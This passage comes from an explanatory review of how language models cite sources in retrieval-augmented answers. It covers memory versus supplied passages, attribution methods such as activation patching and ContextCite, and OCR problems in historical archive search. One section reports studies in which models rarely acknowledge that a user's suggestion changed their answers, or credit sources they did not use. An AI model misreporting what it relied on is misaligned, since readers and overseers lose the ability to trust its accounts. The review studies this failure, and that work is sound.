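| Whether a passage supports the answer, or whether the model favors it over memory | 2 | 0.46–0.51 |

The third row includes versions of the "drop" and "hold" scores that Chuang and colleagues used to train a model to cite. A citation that scores well on those measures may therefore still not show where the answer came from. The best detectors look only at the date, because the other words in a sentence dilute the signal. That was possible because the researchers knew which date they had changed. When a detector had to examine every number in an answer from the 7-billion-weight model, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

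Even the best detector isn't ready to flag citations for readers. At most 45 percent of the answers it flagged really came from memory. If missing one is *c* times as costly as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when

share of flags that are right > 1 ÷ (1 + *c*)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, which no model reached. A historian might consider a miss three times as bad as a false alarm, which lowers the threshold to 25 percent. With that weighting, flagging would have reduced the weighted total of errors by 32 percent for the largest Qwen model, but by 7 percent or less for the other five.

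### When memory and the passage agree

The best detectors measure whether a model has learned a fact, which is different from whether it used that fact. Abbas and colleagues asked the 7-billion-weight Qwen model for the original values without showing it any passages, and it produced 220 of 425. When they then supplied passages with altered values, the model gave the original value for only 29 of those 220 and the false value for the other 191.

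Those 191 cases are hard to interpret. For example, a model may have memorized that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 but follow its documents when they conflict with its memory, and the unaltered passage may also say 1037. If researchers delete the passage, the model still answers 1037, so it apparently didn't need the passage. If they change the date in the passage, the answer changes, so the model apparently did use it. Both results are right, but neither establishes what produced the original answer, because memory and the passage agreed and either could have been the source.

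For this Qwen model, such cases make up about 45 percent of the claims. They are probably just as common when people ask about well-known history, since retrieved pages usually agree with what a model learned in training. Replacing a value creates a conflict that seldom occurs in ordinary use. The test can show whether the model follows the page or its training when the two conflict, but not how much each contributes to a claim when they agree.

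### Evidence from larger models

The models in these citation tests are small and open, with at most 14 billion weights, except for Command R+, which has 104 billion. If the trend among the Qwen models continued, the leading models would rely on memory far more often, but Abbas and colleagues didn't test that. Their best detectors need word-by-word probabilities that the leading closed models don't provide. The replacement test only requires editing the passages and asking again, so researchers could run it on those models now.

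*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested larger models by showing them a single false sentence and then asking about its subject. Most of the 450 questions were about films, books and other creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 percent. When the models had answered the question themselves before seeing the sentence, the rates fell to 85.1 percent for Claude and 84.0 percent for GPT-5.5. Claude adopted the false answer for 95 percent of obscure subjects but 72 percent of well-known ones. An agent that drafts an answer before it searches may therefore rely on its memory more than one that reads first, especially for famous events.

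Models are less likely to follow a document when its claims are implausible. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) instructed GPT-5.2 to answer only from a passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted the model's memory than when the two agreed. Neither experiment asked for citations, so they show which source larger models follow in a conflict but not whether those models cite it honestly.

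Wallat and colleagues propose letting a model name "model memory" as its source. That works only if the model can tell what it relied on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, asked models to finish each answer with a line naming any supplied information it depended on. They then removed the information and asked the question four more times. They counted the information as influential if the model rarely gave the same answer without it.

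Researchers tested whether eleven leading models acknowledge being influenced by an answer the user suggests. When a suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models acknowledged it in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10 percent. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71 percent of the suggestions that had changed its answer, but it also claimed to have been influenced by 65 percent of those that had made no difference.

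For retrieved passages, the evidence comes from smaller models. Qwen3-8B credited 98 percent of the passages that influenced its answers, but also 65 percent of those it hadn't needed. Zhou and colleagues then trained it on its own answers, with the final line corrected to match the result of the removal test. After training, it credited 86 to 92 percent of influential passages and 21 to 38 percent of the others. This is an improvement, but the final line is still wrong too often for a reader to rely on it.

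### Is support enough?

Corroboration, as Worledge and colleagues define it, doesn't depend on how a model came to write a sentence, so a reader could argue that if the source supports the claim, it doesn't matter whether the model used it.

The reply is that a source chosen because it agrees adds little independent confirmation. How little depends on how easily a false claim could have found a source too:

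strength of the evidence = P(a supporting source turns up, if the claim is true) ÷ P(a supporting source turns up, if the claim is false)

Suppose a correct wage figure has a 95 percent chance of being in a published table, while a wrong one has a 2 percent chance of being there by coincidence. These numbers are invented, but with a ratio of about 48, finding the figure is strong evidence that it is correct, no matter when the model looked. Now suppose a model has decided that plague raises wages and searches hundreds of local studies for places where they rose. Its chance of finding such places might be 99 percent if the pattern is real and 90 percent if it isn't. The ratio is 1.1, so the citations provide almost no evidence for the pattern, even if each one is accurate.

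The objection is therefore right for a single, specific fact in a good source, provided the reader opens the source. It is weaker for readers who don't, because they take the citation as a sign that the answer came from a reputable document. Wallat and colleagues argue that such trust is justified only if the model relied on that document. The objection is also weaker for long or technical documents, where a quick look may find a matching sentence but miss the qualification two pages later.

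Faithfulness isn't always an advantage, either. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model corroborates the information it received only if it would have given the same answer without it. If a model remembers a Cairo wage and a passage independently gives the same figure, the reader has two reasons to believe it. But the model may have learned the figure from the article the passage comes from, or from a web page that copied it, and then the reader has only one source.

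Faithful citations are useful for a claim about a pattern, but they don't show whether the model chose its regions fairly. A more relevant experiment would apply the replacement test to the conclusion. Researchers could give a model passages on ten regions, reverse the findings in half of them, and see whether it still concludes that plague raised wages.

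## What happens inside a model when it writes a citation?

Editing a passage and rerunning the model shows whether the answer changes, but not how the model came to cite that passage. With an open model, researchers can also examine the calculations that come just before a citation. The model holds a long list of numbers for each token in the text and updates it in a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward block. The heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, so a head can carry a name from a document to the point where the question repeats it. The feed-forward block then changes the numbers at each token separately, and much of what a model recalls seems to come from these blocks. After the last layer, the model uses the numbers at the final token to give every possible next token a score, called a logit, which is higher for more probable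 tokens.

### Copying activations between two runs

The activations of a head or block are the numbers it produces during a run. In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one run into another and watches how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves the activations from the first prompt, then runs the second while replacing one component's activations with the saved ones. If the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris, that component affects how the model handles the landmark. Repeating this for every component shows which ones have this effect.

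In the study of citing by van Dort and Heuss, the two runs differed in the document. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, answered questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" In the clean run, the document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the corrupted run, it was a sentence of the same form about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation. After the answer, the model could either open a square bracket, which starts a citation, or end the sentence. Van Dort and Heuss subtracted the full stop's logit from the bracket's and measured how far a patch moved this difference:

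score = (patched difference − corrupted difference) ÷ (clean difference − corrupted difference)

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. If copying one block's clean activations into the corrupted run raises the difference to 1, the score is (1 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch restores half the tendency to cite.

### Matching names

The first important step came in the lowest layer, where a feed-forward block changed the activations at "Uganda" in the document. The effect then appeared at "Uganda" in the question. The question had the same wording in both runs, yet swapping the activations at that word was enough to restore or break citing. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the activations there mark the name as one that also occurs in the document.

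Many heads and blocks in layers 10 to 20 then made smaller contributions. One head in layer 15 stood out because corrupting it removed more than 60 percent of the citing behavior, as measured by the logit difference, not the number of citations. In the invented example, a 60 percent loss would lower the difference from 4 to 0.4, and the bracket would still be slightly more probable than the full stop.

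Restoring a single component typically brought back only 10 to 30 percent. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this kind of imbalance with an AND gate, which needs all its inputs, so breaking any one stops the output, but repairing one does nothing while another is still broken. Citing apparently depends on several conditions that must all hold at once.

A head can be necessary for a task without containing the instruction to do it, so it would be a mistake to call the layer 15 head "the citation head". Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads that models of similar size need for simple calculations. One was important for adding and subtracting times, and restoring its activations repaired 82 percent of the damage from removing it. But moving activations from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt didn't specifically transfer addition. The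 patch raised the log-probability of the first prompt's answer by 1.21, while a control patch between prompts with the same operation raised it by 1.34.

The finding about names also has a simpler limitation. The irrelevant documents contained neither the name in the question nor the answer, so the experiment couldn't distinguish a model that matches names from one that checks facts. A better test would include a document that names Uganda but doesn't give its capital. The equivalent for a historian would be a passage about rents in Cairo cited as a source for wages there.

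Van Dort and Heuss suggest that a process running alongside answering may determine whether the model cites, because the model's representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on citing. The evidence is fairly weak, since they also found a cluster of effects at the last tokens of the answer and didn't map the components that produce the answer. Mapping both processes in the same model would show how much they overlap.

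### Turning citing up and down

Van Dort and Heuss then strengthened or weakened the components they had found. Multiplying outputs by 1.2 in the components that promote citing restored more than 90 percent of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Multiplying outputs by 0.6 in the components that citing depends on removed 9 of 13 spurious citations, with a small loss of accuracy. Thirteen cases are too few to estimate the removal rate precisely.

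These results show that the components affect citation, but not that they make it more faithful. When the researchers strengthened the components with a single adjustment for all the questions, the model produced more correct citations but also slightly more spurious ones. So part of the adjustment's effect is to make the model cite more readily, whether or not the citation is correct.

It helped much less with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents. The share of answers that cited all the necessary documents and no others rose from 0.001 to 0.024 across 6,808 questions. Some answers used phrases like "from Document 1", which the scoring missed, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

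The study covers one small model, mostly on short factual questions with a single document. Patching also locates components but doesn't show the paths between them. Van Dort and Heuss did not use path patching, which changes what one component passes to another while leaving its other connections unchanged.

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) examined longer reports that the same Llama model and a smaller one wrote from up to 15 documents. A larger model judged whether the source supported each citation. The feed-forward blocks made larger changes at supported citations than at unsupported ones, which Dassen and colleagues interpret as a sign that what the model learned in training confirmed the document. If they are right, citations may be least reliable on subjects the model learned little about, such as an obscure wage series. But a large change doesn't necessarily contain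 a recalled fact, and the results for the larger of the two models that wrote the reports come from only 572 citations.

### Removing passages at random

Context attribution takes another route. It estimates how much each part of the prompt changed the probability of a statement, without explaining the mechanism. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this in four steps:

1. Software divides the documents into sources, usually sentences.
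2. It removes a random selection of sources and measures how probable the model finds the original statement. It repeats this with other random selections, at least 32 times in their tests.
3. It converts each probability *p* to ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), because a linear formula fits this unbounded scale better than one that stops at 0 and 1.
4. It fits a linear formula that predicts these values from the sources present. Each source's weight in the formula is its attribution score.

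For three sources, the formula is

predicted value = *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + *w*₃*v*₃

where *v* is 1 if a source is present and 0 if it is absent, and *b* is the value with no sources. The fitting method, LASSO, minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, *λ* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + |*w*₃|). The penalty pushes weak weights to zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

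Suppose a model has written "An unskilled worker in Cairo earned 2.7 dinars a month in 1385" from three invented passages:

- Passage 1: "In 1385 unskilled workers in Cairo earned 2.7 dinars a month."
- Passage 2: "Unskilled pay in Cairo was between 2 and 3 dinars in the 1380s."
- Passage 3: "Cairo's markets sold wheat, beans and linen."

Five random selections give these invented results:

| Passages present | Probability of the statement | Converted value |
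|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −2.20 |

Removing passage 3 from the full set changes nothing, so *w*₃ is 0. Passage 3 alone then gives *b* = −2.20. Passage 2 alone gives −1.39, so *w*₂ is 0.81, and the third row gives *w*₁ = 3.58. These weights fit all five rows and show that the statement depended mainly on passage 1. The penalty would shrink the weights a little and might reduce *w*₂ to 0.

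Random removal also works better than removing one source at a time when sources repeat each other. Suppose two textbooks print the same wage, and the statement has a probability of 0.80 with either or both but 0.10 with neither. Removing only one textbook doesn't change the probability, so each appears irrelevant. Random selections sometimes remove both, and a linear fit to the four combinations, without the penalty, gives each book a score of 1.79. The fit isn't exact, because the second copy adds nothing once the first is present, but it identifies both books as sources.

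The scores measure influence, so they can reveal a misreading. If a model reads a fall in wages as a rise, an entailment checker may find no source for the claim, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method should point to the passage the model misread. In their tests, removing the method's top-ranked sources generally lowered the statement's probability by at least as much as removing those chosen by attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. The method also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time.

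Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested ContextCite on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Its scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of sources well, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.97, though this test favors ContextCite because the method is designed to predict such effects. They also trained the models on some of the material and compared the rankings of sources before and after. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, four attribution methods scored only 0.34 to 0.56. A passage's score can drop because the model has learned its contents, so a low score doesn't prove that a source was irrelevant. Abbas and colleagues found that scores from removing passages were only moderately useful for detecting when a model answered from memory.

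### Gradients and whole distributions

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, a method that uses the model's internal calculations to attribute individual words of an answer to source documents. MIRAGE first compares the model's predictions with and without the documents and picks out the words that the documents affected most. For each of these words, it then calculates gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in each token of the documents. It cites the documents that contain the most influential tokens.

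MIRAGE agreed with human citations up to 86.7 percent of the time on short factual answers in five languages, compared with 84.2 percent for a large entailment checker working from translations. On how and why questions from Reddit, the Zephyr model's citation F1 was 30.6 when it wrote its own citations and 45.6 with MIRAGE. Llama 2's F1 rose only from 26.0 to 27.6, and its precision fell. These F1 scores came from an entailment checker, so they measure whether the cited sources support the answer, while MIRAGE is meant to find which sources influenced it.

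In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, Zephyr wrote that entering a code prevents false alarms, but the document said that a code stops the siren after it has gone off. Zephyr and the checker both identified that document as the source, while MIRAGE identified none. Qi and colleagues count MIRAGE's result as a success because the document doesn't support the claim. But if the claim came from a misreading of the document, a method that traces influence should have identified the document.

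ARC-JSD, from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, removes one sentence at a time and keeps the answer fixed. At each token *j* of the answer, it compares the model's probabilities for every possible token, and then adds up the differences:

score(*c*) = Σⱼ JSD(*P*ⱼ with all sentences, *P*ⱼ without sentence *c*)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. The highest-scoring sentence matched the labeled evidence more often than with earlier methods, by about 10.7 percent on average. The method can be up to three times as fast, depending on the comparison. For a set of questions with about 94 sentences each, it needs about 94 extra runs, while the largest version of ContextCite needs 256 and the smallest needs 32.

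Li and colleagues propose marking an answer as "low-evidence" if every sentence in it scores below 0.02 bits. The label could warn readers that the model had relied on memory, but it would also flag an answer that states a wage that appears in two documents.

All these methods have trouble with long answers, in which a conclusion may depend on sentences the model wrote earlier, as a claim about a historical pattern usually does. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents a method that traces credit back through those sentences. If 70 percent of the influence on a conclusion about wages comes from an earlier sentence about Cairo, and that sentence came entirely from one passage, the passage receives 70 percent of the credit. The method raised faithfulness scores by up to 40 percent on average.

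### What an auditor can use

The choice of method depends on how much access an auditor has to the model:

| Method | Runs of the model | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Change a passage and ask again | One or more per change | Ordinary use |
| ContextCite | 32 or more | Probability of a chosen statement |
| ARC-JSD | About one per sentence in the prompt | Probabilities of all possible next tokens |
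| MIRAGE | Two, plus a gradient calculation for each selected word | Weights |
| Activation patching | About one per component and position | Weights |

With an open model, an auditor could compare the passage the model cited with the one that scored highest, and read both if they differ. The scores could also indicate how a passage affected a conclusion such as "plague raised wages in most regions". In ContextCite, a passage with a negative score made the statement less probable, so a strongly negative score for the passage on Spain would show that it had counted against the conclusion, while a score near zero would suggest that it had little effect.

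Cost is less of an obstacle than it was. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that the number of evaluations needed to estimate the effect of removing each token, to within an error *ε*, need not grow with the length of the prompt. It is proportional to

√(log(1/*ε*)) ÷ *ε*

The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly when its attention to tokens is gradually reduced, and the experiments used a model with only 1 billion weights. The method also needs gradients, so it can't be used on closed models.

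If a closed model doesn't supply probabilities, an auditor can remove passages, ask the question several times and count how often the claim still appears. Testing 32 selections of passages with ten answers each takes 320 calls, but the same answers can be used to test every claim in the original response. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a related test for closed models, which gives the model only the selected sentences and uses an entailment checker to see whether its answer still supports the original statement. This test would be less reliable for historical claims if the checker overlooked a changed date.

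Running the closed model's answer through a smaller open model takes less compute, but the scores then apply to the smaller model. *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that smaller substitutes reproduced the original model's attributions less faithfully. The researchers could measure the probabilities of the models they compared, but an auditor couldn't do this for a closed model, and so couldn't check how large the difference was.

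## How well do retrieval and citation work on historical archives?

Most archives hold paper, so software has to turn photographs of the pages into text before a model can search or quote them. If the software misread a page, a citation can match the text exactly and still be wrong about what the page says. Since 2025 researchers have built several search and question-answering systems for archives. Some find documents very well, but only one of five project teams checked by hand whether the cited sources supported the answers.

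Historical archives present difficulties besides misread characters. Old books may have vertical columns, stains or unfamiliar typefaces, and their spelling and vocabulary differ from the searcher's. One collection can contain several languages. A document's date or place may appear only in a file name or a catalog, or nowhere. Speeches and newspapers are often better evidence of what someone believed than of what happened.

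### One misread numeral

Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources*, give an example from Visigothic Spain. Someone asks a retrieval system whom Witeric deposed. The right answer is King Liuva II, but the system answers "Liuva 11". Their example ends with the answer, and the last row of this table adds a citation:

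| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Page image | The book prints "Liuva II" |
| Text recognition | Software reads the Roman numeral as an eleven |
| Search | Witeric's name survived, so the search finds the passage |
| Answer | The model copies "Liuva 11" |
| Citation | The model cites the passage, and an entailment checker finds the same words in it |

The checker approves the citation because it uses the same faulty text as the model. To catch the mistake, someone has to open the page image or already know the king's name.

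A wrong year can look ordinary, so it is harder to notice than an error such as an eleventh King Liuva. *Aligner méthode historique et RAG* (Puren, Bian and colleagues, 2026) includes part of a speech that the bishop Charles-Émile Freppel made in the French parliament in June 1887. He describes Austria's "new" military law, which the text dates to December 6, 1830. It would be odd to call a 56-year-old law new. The software may have misread the date, or the mistake may be in the printed record, and the page image would show which.

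When a claim compares the periods before and after an event, a wrong year can put a case in the wrong period. If software misread 1385 as 1335 in a record of Cairo wages, a wage from after the plague would be counted as evidence of wages before it.

### How much do reading errors matter?

Gómez Rey and colleagues compared 13 ways of extracting text from scholarly writing on the Visigoths, using about 15 pages from each of 15 documents. The best, a program called Marker, had a word accuracy of 97.7 percent, or about nine errors on a page of 400 words. That is a good result, but *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription* (2026) notes that errors in names and search terms do disproportionate harm. Newer recognition models can also modernize the spelling or invent text even when they get nearly every character right.

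Having a language model correct the text afterward frequently made accurate text worse in Gómez Rey and colleagues' tests. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) describes an archive search system that relies on such corrections but also lets users search the uncorrected text. Keeping both versions seems wise, because a model that replaces an unlikely word with a likelier one may remove an old spelling or a rare name.

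Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, measured what reading errors do to answers. Ten recognition models transcribed 570 difficult documents, and the same retrieval system then answered questions from each transcription. One category was historical books with vertical text, traditional characters and damaged pages:

| Transcription of the historical books | Correct answers |
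|---|---|
| Perfect text | 100% |
| HunyuanOCR, the best model | 83.5% |
| Average of the ten models | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o, the worst | 8.6% |

The perfect score may be partly due to how the questions were chosen, since GPT-5 reached only 89.8 percent with perfect text in another of the experiments. Even so, the choice of recognition software made a difference of 75 points. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may read such books better.

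Much of the trouble with these books comes from reading order. A model that reads vertical columns as horizontal lines can recognize every character and still produce nonsense. On documents where formatting affects meaning, the average recognition score was 82.9 percent, but only 52.8 percent of the answers were right. In one contract, software left out the strikethrough marks on deleted words, so a deadline came out as "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". An account book in which a clerk had crossed out one wage and written another would carry the same risk.

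Changing the search method doesn't repair this damage. The losses followed much the same pattern when Sun and colleagues replaced the vector search with keyword search or a different embedding model. GPT-5 was also less accurate overall when shown images of the retrieved pages (52.9 percent) than when given the recognized text (73.5 percent).

### Searching French debates and newspapers

TRACE, which Bian, Puren and Cafiero (2026), in *TRACE*, built for historians of the French Third Republic, finds documents but doesn't write answers. Its test collection has 3,386 documents from 1887, taken from parliamentary debates and two Paris newspapers with different politics. The search has five steps:

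1. A model splits the question into sub-questions, each aimed at one part of the collection.
2. Keyword, vector and date searches supply the first candidates.
3. The model searches further and accepts, rejects or holds each passage it reads. When it accepts one, it writes a reason of up to 120 characters.
4. At the end of each sub-question, it reconsiders the passages it held.
5. Software ranks the documents by how many sub-questions accepted them, and the model uses its written reasons to order ties.

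In the tests, splitting the question added 8.9 points, the largest gain, and holding a passage added half a point. Holding a passage is useful because its relevance may become clear only later, as often happens in an archive.

Bian and colleagues scored the system on 1,752 questions, each with a list of the documents needed to answer it:

recall at 10 = needed documents among the first ten results ÷ all needed documents

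| System | All questions | Questions needing one document | Questions comparing sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 64.3% | 77.4% | 18.0% |
| Vector search | 73.4% | 87.9% | 30.2% |
| HippoRAG 2, which uses a graph | 73.7% | 87.9% | 32.3% |
| MA-RAG, a team of agents | 58.6% | 63.6% | 27.3% |
| TRACE | 85.6% | 89.3% | 67.4% |

TRACE barely beats plain vector search when one document is enough to answer the question. It helps mainly when the question requires comparing sources, which historians need to do far more often than typical web users. It costs about two cents a question.

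Of the needed documents that TRACE missed, the model found 36.8 percent in a search but judged them irrelevant. Another 36.5 percent never turned up in a search, and the rest stayed on hold or ranked below tenth place. The design calls for a written reason only when the model accepts a passage. Reasons for rejections would help a historian find the documents the model wrongly rejected, which were the largest group of misses.

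The ranking also calls for some caution. Bian and colleagues treat a document's acceptance under several sub-questions as convergent evidence from separate searches, but the searches aren't fully independent because each later sub-question starts with a briefing on what the earlier ones found. A document can also be relevant to several sub-questions and still contain wrong information about all of them.

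The test covers a single year, and some prompts assume a collection of debates and newspapers. Twenty-four researchers at six institutions have had access to the system since March 2026.

### Keeping the search in the right year

Vector search treats a date as ordinary text, so in a long series of similar records it can return evidence from the wrong decade. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation System for Accurate and Contextual Historical Analysis*, Lee, Ali and Hwang (2025) built a question-answering system for the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, a daily record of the Korean court covering 472 years. The system scored about 23 to 50 points higher than GPT-4o and an OpenAI assistant on a 100-point scale. According to Bian and colleagues, Lee's team found that filtering by date made searches substantially more precise.

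The clearest measurement comes from *ArchiveLens* (Wu, Yang and Deng, 2026), which converted 445 fire-insurance map sheets of Chicago into a searchable collection. The sheets, from 1918, 1920, 1923 and 1950, label buildings by use and color them by construction material. One program traces the buildings, another identifies the material from the color, and a model reads the labels. The system then searches the resulting records by meaning and discards any that don't meet the question's limits, such as the year.

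On 50 questions, the combined search found a suitable record 94 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for keywords and filters alone and 70 percent for similarity alone. Of the 250 records the similarity search returned, 119 fell outside the question's date or sheet limits. When asked for a metal refinery on the 1918 sheets, it returned a genuine record of one from 1920, which a careless reader could easily have accepted.

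Date filters work only if the dates are right. Wu and colleagues gave the model each sheet's file name, which includes the city and year, and the model identified both correctly on all 20 sheets they checked. Many archives don't have file names like these. If a date were misread, a filter would exclude the right document, and the user would see no sign that it existed.

Evidence from the right years can still give a false pattern. In the system's comparison of 1918 and 1920, homes made up 64.8 percent of Chicago building records in the first year and 47.9 percent in the second. The sheets for those years cover different parts of the city, so the drop doesn't show a real change in the city's share of housing. The system labels the result as a comparison of available records instead of a change over time.

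### An assistant for local history

*A Citation-Grounded Question Answering Assistant* (Duan and Guo, 2026) describes HistoRAG, a tool designed for teachers preparing lessons. It is unrelated to Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann's system of the same name at Humboldt University. Duan and Guo's tool covers 36 scanned volumes and about 20,000 catalog records from one region, and sends each question to a text search, a database, a knowledge graph, or a combination of these.

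The system answered 82.0 percent of 350 test questions correctly, compared with 68.0 percent for keyword retrieval and 46.3 percent for vector retrieval. Vector search had done better than keyword search on the French collection, so an archive should test both on its own documents. Without the collection, the same model answered only 8.6 percent correctly, which suggests that few of the answers came from recall.

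| Type of question | Duan and Guo's assistant | Keyword retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and lists | 92.5% | 54.7% |
| Single facts | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Dates and times | 96.8% | 87.1% |
| Facts from two volumes | 48.5% | 29.4% |

The database gave the largest gain, on counts and lists. Plain keyword retrieval was better for single facts. The assistant still gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions that combined two volumes.

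The assistant also keeps a record of how confident the recognition model was in each line:

confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Each *p* is the probability the model gave to one token. Suppose a line has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.99 and one doubtful digit with 0.50. The line's confidence is 0.92, so the average almost hides the doubtful digit. Duan and Guo also define a second score, the lowest probability in the line, which is 0.50 here and would point a historian to the problem. But a model can be confident and wrong, and they haven't yet compared these scores with manual transcriptions.

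Passages with low confidence rank lower. One with an average confidence of 0.80 keeps about 70 percent of its search score. This is reasonable for a teacher who wants a legible source, but it could skew a collection of cases toward districts whose records are in good condition.

The accuracy figures are also a poor measure of reading errors. A model wrote the questions about facts and dates from the transcribed passages, so if the transcription software misread a year, the wrong year could be scored as the correct answer.

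### Newspapers that take sides

Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-RAG for Historical Newspapers*, worked with 4,711 Swiss newspaper articles about nuclear power from 1971 to 1986. To find these articles in a larger collection, they also had to search for misspellings produced by text recognition, such as "atornique" for "atomique". They then machine-translated the articles from French and German into English. They found no serious errors in the roughly 100 translations they checked, but a historian quoting an article would still have to go back to the original.

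Topic-RAG sorts the articles into topics and searches only the topics closest to the question. For the main test, a small Llama model wrote question-and-answer pairs from single articles, and the researchers chose and edited 50 of them. Topic-RAG's answers were closer to the reference answers than those of ordinary retrieval. However, scores based on similar wording are a poor test for history, because an answer with the wrong year shares almost every word with the right one.

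Historians also tried nine harder questions. When asked to list scientific experts, the system correctly named the director of a nuclear power company. It also wrongly linked the head of a Catholic missionary society to concerns about nuclear waste. Software had merged two separate articles into one, so the passage the model read mentioned both.

The historians cared less about the reactors themselves than about how newspapers had presented them. One asked whether the media had created a sense of fear. The system quoted a complaint in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that the mass media inflated negative news. Murugaraj and colleagues call this result encouraging. The passage is relevant, but it is evidence of one newspaper's opinion of the others, not evidence that the media spread fear.

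The French material has a similar problem. Puren and colleagues print a test question about how "the press" described right-wing opposition to the 1887 military law. The reference answer is that the press called the opposition unpatriotic, but the only newspaper among the source documents is *L'Intransigeant*. A system would score full marks for attributing one paper's opinion to the whole press. For a claim about public opinion, the citation should identify who was speaking, and the answer should attribute the opinion only to them.

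### Were the citations checked?

Requiring a citation in the prompt is easy, and it's a poor substitute for testing whether the source supports the claim:

| System | Handling of sources | What its builders tested |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Keeps a record of how it found each document | Whether it finds the needed documents |
| Duan and Guo's assistant | Prompt requires a citation after every fact | Whether answers are correct |
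| Topic-RAG | Keeps document and passage identifiers | Similarity to reference answers, and nine historians' questions |
| Joseon system | Its builders call clear citations essential | Performance against two OpenAI systems |
| ArchiveLens | Prompt requires a citation for every fact | Correct answers, and whether the cited sheet supports them |

Wu and colleagues checked 250 answers by hand. Fifty of the questions asked for things the maps don't record, such as a building's architect, and the system declined all of them. It cited the right sheet for all of the other 200, so the true failure rate for questions like these is probably below about 1.5 percent.

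That result is excellent, but the task was fairly easy. The questions came from the system's own records, and about a third of the answerable questions in the full set asked only for the source. Citing a sheet is also imprecise, since the 1918 sheets average 72 buildings each.

Even with the right sheet, some answers contained mistakes or unsupported claims. Wu and colleagues report that, on average, 95.6 percent of answers met the stricter standard that the cited evidence support everything in the answer. They averaged five rounds of 40 answerable questions each, but four of the five percentages can't come from 40 answers, so it isn't clear what they counted. In one answer, the model read "Auto St'ge", meaning automobile storage, as "Auto Stage". It also called the area Chicago's "historic downtown core", which the map doesn't show.

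Counting buildings would be riskier than looking one up. In a separate test of 627 labels, the model got the building's use exactly right 85.3 percent of the time, but it recognized only 60.9 percent of stores. When it missed one of the rarer uses, it usually recorded the building as a dwelling or unknown. A count of stores would therefore tend to be too low, even if every sheet were cited correctly.

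### What should an archive system record?

Puren and colleagues argue that a historian should be able to criticize the software's work as well as the document, and they set three conditions. Traceability means a reader can find the exact document and passage. Auditability means a reader can inspect each step that led to the answer, from transcription to search settings. *Discutabilité* means a reader can contest a statement because the system separates the evidence from the interpretation.

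Their practical proposal has five parts:

- Give every source a stable reference and list what software has done to its text.
- Mark which parts of an answer are quotation, paraphrase or inference.
- Show the text around each passage, along with sources that disagree.
- Save the prompts, settings, model version and index so that others can repeat the search and tell a retrieval error from a writing error.
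- Decline to answer when the evidence is too weak.

Puren and colleagues also suggest labeling each statement as attested, inferred or undecidable. For example, the statement that an unskilled worker in Cairo earned 2.7 dinars a month in 1385 could be labeled attested. The claim that labor shortages caused wages to rise would be inferred, and the direction of wages in Iraq would be undecidable. The labels would help only if they were accurate, and models often misreport what they relied on. Puren and colleagues offer all this as a position to debate and haven't tested it.

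Combining their requirements with TRACE's verdicts gives a record like this for each claim:

| Item | Contents | An error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Archive reference | Institution, shelfmark or permanent identifier, edition and date | The system used a later edition |
| Page image | The whole page, with the passage marked | The page says 1385 and the text says 1335 |
| Transcription | The text, the software version, doubtful characters, and any correction or translation | A correction replaced a rare name |
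| Search terms | Every query, the date limits and the collections searched | The system searched only for rising wages |
| Rejected documents | Passages it found but didn't use, with reasons | It discarded the evidence from Spain |

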